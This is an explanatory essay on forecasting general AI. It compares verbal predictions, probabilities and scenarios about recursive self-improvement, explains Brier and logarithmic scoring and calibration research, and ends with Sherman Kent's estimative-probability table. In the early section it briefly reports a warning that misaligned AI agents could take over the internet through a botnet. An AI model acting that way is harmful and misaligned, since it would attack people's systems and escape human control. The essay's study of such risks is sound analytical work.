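# Numerical probabilities and qualitative predictions in forecasts about general AI

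## Three ways to state a forecast about general AI

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Forecasts about it take three forms. A qualitative prediction is a claim about the future, with its likelihood put into words such as "probably" or left out. A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 100% attached to a stated event with a deadline. A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, with or without a probability.

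The forms are easiest to compare when the subject stays the same. Much of the debate over general AI in 2026 was about whether AI systems would soon build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, or RSI. If each system can design and train a better one, progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists this ability among the competing definitions of AGI.

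### The forecast in words

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

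Amodei's statement describes the present but also implies a forecast, since a process that has started will presumably continue. He commits to a direction and a cause, but gives no threshold for when the process counts as started, no date for its completion, and no probability that it will ever be complete.

The missing threshold matters because Amodei's own company had used the term more strictly three months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". Amodei evidently meant a more gradual process in which AI does a growing share of the work. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, later said that Claude led about zero per cent of the process of building a new model at the start of the year,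 3% by March and 26% by August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Amodei's sentence is consistent with self-improvement having started at either 3% or 26%. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", where "full" seems to distinguish the stricter sense from the gradual one. He said that month that models could not yet build successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future". That phrase, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, also gives no date.

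Amodei's claim about the cause can be checked, and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has examined it at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's part in the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate of AI's part as about 80%. This is decent support for Amodei's "driven primarily by", though it covers one company and he wrote about an industry. His claim about the future is much harder to check, because if no AI system has built its successor by 2035, he can fairly reply that he only said it was starting.

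A date alone would not fix this. In the same September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast has a deadline, but "could" is compatible with both a 2% chance and an 80% chance.

Such statements are still useful. They show what the head of a leading laboratory, who sees data that outsiders don't, believes is happening and which way he would push policy. But a reader can't use them to work out how much insurance to buy.

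### The forecast in numbers

In the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 60% (Clark, 2026). He said that, if pushed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%. He based his forecast on public evidence, such as AI systems scoring near the maximum on coding benchmarks, reproducing research papers and fine-tuning smaller models. His figure for 2027 was lower because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, and AI had not yet shown much of it.

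Clark's 60% is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly he expects an AI system to build its successor in the years 2026 to 2028, given what he knows. It can't be a frequency, because nobody can run those years a thousand times and count how often the event happens. A bet helps show what the number means. If a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, someone whose degree of belief is 60% should think $60 a fair price for it, and should be as willing to sell at that price as to buy. Two people with different information can hold different numbers about the same event without either having made a mistake.

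Beliefs in this form have to follow the rules of probability. An event with a 60% chance of happening has a 40% chance of not happening, and a later deadline can never have a lower probability than an earlier one. Clark's two figures also imply others that he didn't write down. Suppose his 30% is the chance that such a system exists by the end of 2027. That leaves a 30% chance that it first appears in 2028 and a 40% chance that it appears later or never. If 2027 ends without such a system, the chance of one appearing in 2028 becomes a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. It is 30/70, or about 43%, because 2028 accounts for 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points. A reader can work this out without asking Clark, though he may well have learned things by then that change his mind.

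No single outcome can refute Clark's 60% forecast, because it leaves a 40% chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2028. If it doesn't happen, anyone who said 10% would gain credibility and anyone who said 95% would lose it, but it takes many forecasts to find out whether the events a forecaster puts at 60% happen about 60% of the time. Clark also offers a stricter test in words, which he can be held to. He writes that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a "fundamental deficiency" in the current technological paradigm.

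The weaker part of the forecast is its description of the event, which Clark words differently in two places in the same essay. The opening describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor with no human involved, while a passage near the end describes a frontier model that "is able to" train a successor version of itself. A model might plausibly be able to build its successor but never get the chance to try, or it might train one using ideas that people supplied. It is unclear which of these cases would count as the forecast coming true.

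A numerical probability can be used in calculations. Suppose a ministry can spend 10 million now on a precaution that saves 50 million if such a system exists by the end of 2027, and nothing otherwise. The expected savings exceed the cost at any probability above 20%. The ministry would therefore have reason to spend the money if it accepted Clark's estimate of 30%, but not if it accepted another adviser's estimate of 10%, and the two advisers can see exactly where they differ.

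In October Clark revised his forecast in words rather than numbers. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as now thinking it "more likely" that full RSI becomes possible in 2027, whereas he had previously thought 2028 more likely. This wording leaves the size of the change unclear. If the halfway point of his probability now falls in 2027, his earlier 30% has risen to at least 50%. If he means only that 2027 is a likelier year than 2028, 35% would be enough. The first reading fits his May figures better, because those gave the two years equal shares and put the halfway point in 2028, but it is still a guess. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) gives both the earlier 30% and the new wording, and notes that TasteVal, a test that helped change his view, did not check whether models can build their own successors.

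### The forecast as a story

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, presented the same subject as a dated narrative with figures and two alternative endings. They call it their best guess and also "one of many possible futures", so it would be unfair to treat it as a bet on every step. A forecast of this kind is mainly a claim about which developments bring about which others. One wrong detail does little harm to that claim, but if the early steps happen and the later ones don't follow, that casts doubt on it. Readers can check the story against events as they happen, and may notice questions that a single percentage would never have raised. They can't tell how likely the whole course of events is unless the forecasters tell them.

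### Turning "AGI will probably arrive soon" into a question

In the forecast "AGI will probably arrive soon", every word except "will" needs to be made more precise. "Soon" can easily be replaced with a date and "probably" with a number, but "arrive" is harder to define. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, most likely inside the company that developed it, when widely adopted products use it, and when it has measurable effects on the economy or on security. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

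"AGI" is the least clear of the four terms. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Part of this 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the events, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, and part is probably an effect of how the questions were worded. Definitions can also vary within a single document. The summary of the RAND report, which discloses that language models drafted most of its text and that staff checked it, defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform humans at every task. A later chapter defines it as systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A forecaster could reasonably give very different dates for those two events.

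Forecasting a much narrower milestone than general AI helps, up to a point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the three had moved their forecasts slightly earlier still. But the milestone depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will probably never face, so somebody still has to say what evidence would show that it has been reached.

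Settling it is the job of resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event happened. A question "resolves" when someone applies them. One attempt at the AGI sentence might run like this:

> Will a named testing institute publish a result by 31 December 2030 showing that a single AI system, working without human help, matches or beats the median professional on more than half of 1,000 tasks? The tasks must be chosen at random from every occupation that people do at a computer. If the institute publishes no such result by then, the answer is no.

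A forecaster can put 55% on that, and on the first day of 2031 anyone can look up the answer. But the precise wording makes the forecast depend on more than the progress of AI. Because of the question's last sentence, the forecaster must also predict the institute's budget, and the question will resolve "no" if a company keeps its general AI secret. The question might also wrongly resolve "yes" if all thousand tasks take an hour, because a system could pass without being able to run a month-long project. And if "the median professional" is changed to "the best professional", the forecaster has to lower the 55% even though their opinion about AI hasn't changed.

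Sarma and colleagues at RAND see the same difficulty on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that pools the probabilities of many forecasters. "Reaching AGI" doesn't resolve cleanly as a forecasting question, so a platform has to pick a narrower target that someone can verify. Narrower targets are easier to meet, and Sarma and colleagues think this likely makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. In early 2026 the Metaculus median stood at about 2033. Part of the gap between that and the survey's 2047 is probably due to the narrower target rather than disagreement about technology.

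Conditional forecasts can also become impossible to check. Sellitto said in December that models might train the next generation entirely by themselves "maybe as early as next year", but "absent any intervention". He gave no probability, and his employer is campaigning for such an intervention. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If governments impose a similar wait, nobody will find out whether Sellitto was right. Forecasters usually cancel a conditional question when its condition fails.

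Clark attached no condition to his 60%, so it should already include the chance that companies or governments slow things down. The arithmetic for combining the two cases is

P(built) = P(built | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(built | slowdown) × P(slowdown),

where the upright bar means "given". With invented figures, take a forecaster who thinks the event 70% likely without a slowdown, 30% likely with one, and a slowdown 25% likely. Her overall figure is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, which comes to 60%. A colleague who agrees with her about the technology but thinks a slowdown 75% likely arrives at 40%. They look like an optimist and a sceptic about AI, and their whole disagreement is about politics.

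Published forecasts often leave this separation to the reader. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under, without stating a condition. He then makes a conditional forecast without a number, saying that if nobody does anything to slow progress, still not having such AI at the end of 2028 would be "surprising to me but not shocking". Conditional forecasts are usually more useful to a government. As the RAND paper observes, knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

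### Vague claims and bare claims

Forecasts about general AI differ in two ways that people often treat as one. A forecast can be expressed in words or numbers, and it can be a detailed story or a bare claim.

| | Likelihood in words, or missing | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare claim** | Amodei: self-improvement "is starting to happen" | Clark: about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| **Detailed story** | A month-by-month narrative with no probabilities | *AI 2027* |

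A forecast in any of the four boxes can be vague. "There is a 70% chance that AGI arrives soon" gives a number but is still vague, because nobody could say in 2030 whether it had come true. "A Claude model will very probably train its successor without human help before 2029" is fairly definite about the event and vague only about the likelihood.

Adding detail to a forecast also makes it less likely to come true, while making it vaguer has the opposite effect. If Clark's forecast also said that the successor will appear first in a Chinese laboratory, it would have one more way to fail. With "before long" in place of "by the end of 2028", it would be nearly impossible for it to fail. Critics of AI forecasts tend to conflate objections to numbers with objections to detail. A critic who calls Clark's 60% false precision is objecting to the number, and would presumably be happier with "likely".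 Distrusting *AI 2027* because so many things have to go a particular way is an objection to its detail, and would be just as strong if the forecast contained no figures.

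## How probability forecasts are scored and calibration is learned

Nobody can judge Clark's 60% by a single outcome, but people can score a forecaster who has put numbers on many events. The scoring rules work for any event with a deadline and a clear answer. But most of the evidence on how forecasters improve comes from geopolitics and general-knowledge quizzes, where the answers arrive within months or minutes. A forecast about general AI may take a decade to resolve.

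### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and Σ means "add up over all the forecasts". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The original version, from 1950, adds up the squared gaps between probability and outcome for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". Its score on a yes-or-no question is exactly twice as large, so scores from two publications are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

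The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

In this form, too, lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

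q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on her belief. The term (p − q)² penalizes any gap between her forecast and her belief, and it is zero only when p = q. If she believes 60%, she expects a score of 0.24 from saying 60%, 0.28 from saying 80% and 0.40 from saying 100%. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = q.

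Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the score were the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.48 if she reported her honest 60% and a better score, 0.40, if she claimed certainty, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) explains that proper rules are standard because they give forecasters no incentive to lie about their beliefs.

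The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% probability and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.980 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. The choice of rule therefore matters for forecasts of rare disasters, where a policy may depend on whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

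### Building and reading a calibration table

Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events in AI, such as a company releasing a certain model by June, and 14 of them happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 70% chance, and B gives every event a 95% chance. C gives a 90% chance to ten events, nine of which happen, and a 50% chance to the other ten, five of which happen.

To build a calibration table, sort the resolved forecasts by stated probability and work out what share of each group came true.

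| Forecaster | Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 95% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.2725 |
| C | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.17 (all 20) |
| C | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | |

A's forecasts differed from the outcome by 0.3 in 14 cases and by 0.7 in six, so A's score is (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49)/20 = 0.21. The logarithmic rule ranks the three in the same order, with scores of 0.61 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.51 for C.

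Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happened, and A and C are perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify. Below 50%, overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too low, such as giving a 5% chance to events that happen 30% of the time. B would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which requires no knowledge of AI.

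A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for telling one question from another. A only had to know that about 70% of such developments happen. C also discriminates, meaning that C gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A ministry with money to prepare for ten of the 20 developments could pick the ten that C put at 90% and be right on about nine. With only A's forecasts, it would have to pick at random and could expect to be right on about seven.

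The Brier score combines these qualities, and simple arithmetic separates them again:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that came true. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 70%. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone, because it depends only on the questions. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so A's score is 0.21. B's calibration error is (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, which is the whole difference between B's score and A's. C has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.04, which lowers C's score to 0.17.

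Ranking people on calibration alone can therefore place a better forecaster below a worse one. Suppose forecaster D says 80% for the 14 events that happen and 20% for the six that don't. D is underconfident and has a calibration error of 0.04, so a ranking by calibration would put D behind A, even though D separated the two groups perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.04. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) likewise warns that, in tests of AI forecasters, calibration "can penalize useful forecasting".

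Real tables are also never this tidy. Even if each of someone's 90% forecasts has exactly a 90% chance of coming true, there is about a 26% chance that eight or fewer out of ten will. B's record is harder to blame on luck. If each of the 95% forecasts had really had a 95% chance, 14 or fewer of the 20 would have come true about once in 3,000 attempts. But that calculation treats the questions as independent, and questions about AI often aren't, since one new law or technical advance could settle half of them together. Twenty linked questions may provide no more evidence than five independent ones.

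### One hour of training

The largest experiments on forecasting skill took place in a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Five university-based teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how one team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time while a question was open, and the project averaged their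 Brier scores over the days the question was open.

The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the second year, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference is about 0.025, somewhat more than half the distance between A and C in the 20-question example. These figures cover only volunteers who kept going long enough to answer more than 30 questions in a year.

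In its first year the project also tried a course in scenario thinking, which taught people to question their assumptions and work out best and worst cases. Chang and colleagues found that it improved scores by 11%, about as much as the training in probability. Mellers and colleagues, whose larger sample included people working in teams, found that scenario training helped, but less than probability training.

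At the end of the first year, the project put its top 2%, 60 people, into their own teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year they were the most accurate group by a wide margin, which would be unlikely if luck had put them at the top. Forecasting was much harder early on. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5 on this scale, so the untrained people did barely better than that when forecasting a few months ahead, and general AI may be much further off.

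Some researchers doubt that the training made people better forecasters. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model meant to separate ability from other influences on the scores. In their analysis, the benefits of training and teams shrank, disappeared or reversed. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so a good score might partly reflect picking easy questions and waiting for news. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that accurate forecasters must be skilled at choosing questions and timing their answers. She has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

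Because the project assigned people at random, its results are strong evidence that training improved scores. The two sides disagree about what the trained people got better at. The critics' point applies more strongly to general AI than to geopolitics, because someone asked by a government for the probability of AGI by 2035 can't switch to an easier question or wait until late 2034 to answer.

### How sure the forecasters were

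Brier scores mix calibration with discrimination, so they don't show whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined this directly using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the project's volunteers over three years. They compared the probability each forecast gave to its most likely answer with how often such answers proved correct. On average, people were 65.4% confident and 63.3% correct, so they were overconfident by about two percentage points, compared with about nine in earlier laboratory studies.

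Among people working alone, overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it. In teams, it was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it. For those working alone, training lowered average confidence by 1.4 points and raised the share of correct answers by 0.8 points, so lower confidence accounted for more of the improvement than greater accuracy did.

Despite the good averages, people were overconfident at the top of the scale. They declared themselves certain in 7.8% of forecasts but were right in only 84% of those, and at 95% confidence they were right 90% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, a single wrong forecast at 100% would have permanently ruined a person's score. Moore and colleagues suspect that some of the boldest early forecasts were gambles, which would make sense on a public leaderboard. Under a proper rule, honest forecasting is the best way to get a good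 average score, but someone who mainly wants to come first may do better by taking risks.

The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers. Volunteers who rated themselves more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. Moore and colleagues think regular feedback was probably important, but everyone received it, so their experiment can't show how much it contributed.

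How far this applies to general AI depends largely on the time horizon. IARPA generally chose questions that would resolve within a year. Moore and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, in which political experts who forecast long-term outcomes in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 points. People who forecast short-term outcomes outside their fields were overconfident by about three points. An AI researcher giving a date for AGI looks more like the experts making long-term forecasts in their own fields than like the project's volunteers.

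### Writing down the case against

One way to improve calibration needs no feedback. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence in favour of the answer they have already chosen. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer answered ten questions normally. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers.

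With ordinary instructions, people were 72.0% sure of their answers and 62.9% right, so they were overconfident by about nine points. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% sure and 66.9% right, which reduced their overconfidence to less than three points. Most of that improvement came from better answers. The Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

A second experiment tested which kind of reason improved calibration. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing a contrary reason reduced calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009, the only statistically significant improvement among the three groups. This result is weaker than the first experiment's. Overconfidence fell only from 7.4 to 5.2 points, and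 the group that wrote both kinds of reason showed no clear gain. The researchers also excluded 11 people from the contrary group because they had written mostly supporting reasons, and these may have been the people who most needed the exercise.

The method takes little effort, and people forecasting general AI can use it today. Before putting 80% on general AI by 2035, a forecaster can write down the best reason why it won't have arrived by then. Only the outcomes of many forecasts would show whether this step had helped.

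### Feedback, apps and a cautious AI

Training with feedback has had mixed results. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it didn't carry over to tasks with different content. People had probably learned to give lower probabilities, which is useful, but not which of their beliefs to doubt.

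Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that calibration and discrimination improve with different kinds of feedback. Performance feedback, which shows people how their confidence compares with their accuracy, reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. Environmental feedback, which teaches people about the subject they are judging, improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. If the same holds for AI, a year of reading technical papers could make someone better at telling likely advances from unlikely ones but also more overconfident.

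Short calibration courses can improve forecasts of real events. In a study they call exploratory, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) tested an app on 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The researchers report that less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy.

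A longer course had less clear benefits for professionals. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports tests of 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts began overconfident on questions that asked for a range, such as the population of a city, and became better calibrated, but on true-or-false questions they began underconfident and became more underconfident. The study had no untrained comparison group, but this pattern is hard to explain as a general improvement in judgment. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew.

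Greenberg, the lead developer of Calibrate Your Judgment, a training app from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, designed a "Practical" scoring rule to be intuitive for learners, even if that meant giving up strict properness. Martin and Mandel (2025) tested training with this rule in another trial, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*. They gave one group their Practical scores after every answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block of questions. Neither this training nor a simpler version improved calibration. People who scored high on open-minded thinking were better calibrated to begin with, but they didn't improve more than others.

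An experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) helps to explain why training can fail. In it, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged how likely each cell was to be cancerous. They practised with the right answers, then with predictions from an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test on their own. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that accurate. Another saw corrected probabilities, usually close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the system's verdict on each cell.

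Only the people who saw the cautious numbers became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063, almost the same as B's in the 20-question example, to 0.041. The corrected numbers were right for a system with 94% accuracy, but the novices were right only about 70% of the time and were already overconfident, so that level of confidence was too high for them to copy. The cautious group did not improve more than the others at telling the cells apart. Its members had learned to be less certain in general, much like the Canadian analysts, and this helped because the novices had started out too certain. They were tested in the same session as the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

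Anyone training AI forecasters would therefore first need to know whether each forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. In the earlier example, teaching them all to be less confident would improve B's forecasts but make D's worse.

### Why predictions in words give no such feedback

Suppose A had written "likely" instead of 70% for each of the 20 questions. If 14 of the events happened, nobody could tell A whether to be more or less confident next time, because "likely" would fit 12 or 17 just as well. A's forecasts would have no Brier score or calibration error because they would give no probability to compare with the outcomes.

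Verbal forecasts allow a weaker check if the events are clearly defined. If the events someone calls "very likely" happen more often than the ones they call "possible", that person can discriminate between more and less likely events. We can also count how many of the "very likely" events happened. But if 80% did, the forecaster still has to say whether "very likely" meant 80% or 95%, and they already know which answer makes their forecasts look better.

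Moore and colleagues make a similar complaint about intelligence reports, which rarely contain numbers. Without numbers, it is unclear what would count as a good forecast, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a bad one. They add that analysts may prefer to be vague because their political masters look for someone to blame when things go wrong. The head of an AI company who says that something "could" happen is similarly hard to hold accountable.

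Putting a number on general AI doesn't bring quick feedback either, but in the meantime a forecaster can put numbers on next quarter's model releases, benchmark results and laws, and learn from the outcomes. None of these experiments tested whether someone who is well calibrated over three months will also be well calibrated over ten years. One reason to doubt it is that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training failed to carry over even from one set of questions to another.

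## What is lost when a probability is put into words

A forecaster who writes "unlikely" instead of 30% can lose information in two ways. The reader may take the word to mean 10%. And even a reader who knows the word's official definition, say 20 to 45%, can't tell which number in that range the forecaster meant. Researchers have used surveys to measure such misreadings since the 1960s. They later used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that recruited and trained volunteers, to measure how much accuracy is lost when a range replaces a number.

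### The Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, assessed the plan. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the chiefs privately agreed that it had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April and were quickly defeated.

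In a memorandum to the defence secretary on 3 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed an earlier plan, for a landing near the town of Trinidad. They were favourable about the first stage of the fighting but warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The phrase "fair chance of ultimate success" came after that warning. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the published documents, treats the phrase as conditional on significant local support within the first two days.

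The chiefs may therefore have left out both a number and whether it assumed an uprising. Suppose they thought an uprising was 50% likely, and success 60% likely with an uprising and impossible without one. The overall probability of success would then be 30%, and "a fair chance" could have referred to either the 60% or the 30%. Saying only "30%" would have corrected Kennedy's impression of the odds without telling him that success required an uprising. The 30% figure became public in a 1979 book, by which time everyone involved had a reason to remember having had doubts.

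### Sherman Kent's table

*Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, describes a CIA estimate from March 1951 of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. The estimate called an attack "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, a historian who helped to run the office that produced it, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

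Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to set fixed meanings for words for probability. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but abandoned that scale because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers wouldn't have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and made a scale with five steps. US intelligence agencies have used a seven-step scale since 2015.

| Phrase | Kent's table | US scale, 2015 |
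|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | | 80–95% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

Kent left "possible" out of his table. He wanted analysts to save it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to put "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. He listed "could" as a synonym, but noticed that "the Soviets could develop a radar" may mean only that they have the ability. In Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet, "could" expresses possibility and "capable" expresses ability, so under Kent's rules the warning would carry no odds.

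Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians", resisted the table. They thought that precise definitions gave language a bogus exactness, and they liked phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds without stating any. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and won't notice how carefully a writer has chosen between "probable" and "almost certain". His efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail", according to the introduction to the CIA's republication of the essay.

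Kent also found that his table made it harder to describe an important event with a 30% chance of happening. An analyst who follows the table has to call the event "improbable", which Kent thought would sound much more negative than the analyst intended. Clark's 30% for automated AI research by the end of 2027 is such a case, and a minister who hears that it is "unlikely" may stop listening.

### How far apart readers are

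Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 of the policy officials who read their work. They chose a probability for each phrase in steps of ten points. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people came within ten points of the most common answer. These are some of the analysts' results:

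| Phrase | Most common answer | Share within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Should | 70% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Analysts agreed fairly well on what "likely" meant, although one in six gave a probability outside a 20-point range. They agreed poorly on "should", which the Joint Chiefs used about the air operations, the parachute drop and the beach landing. Policy officials tended to read the stronger phrases lower than the analysts did. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, compared with the analysts' 90%, so an official who had to act on a warning could read it as ten points less probable than the analyst meant. Wark ran the survey informally and couldn't rule out that people in the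 same office had compared answers, which would have made agreement look better than it was.

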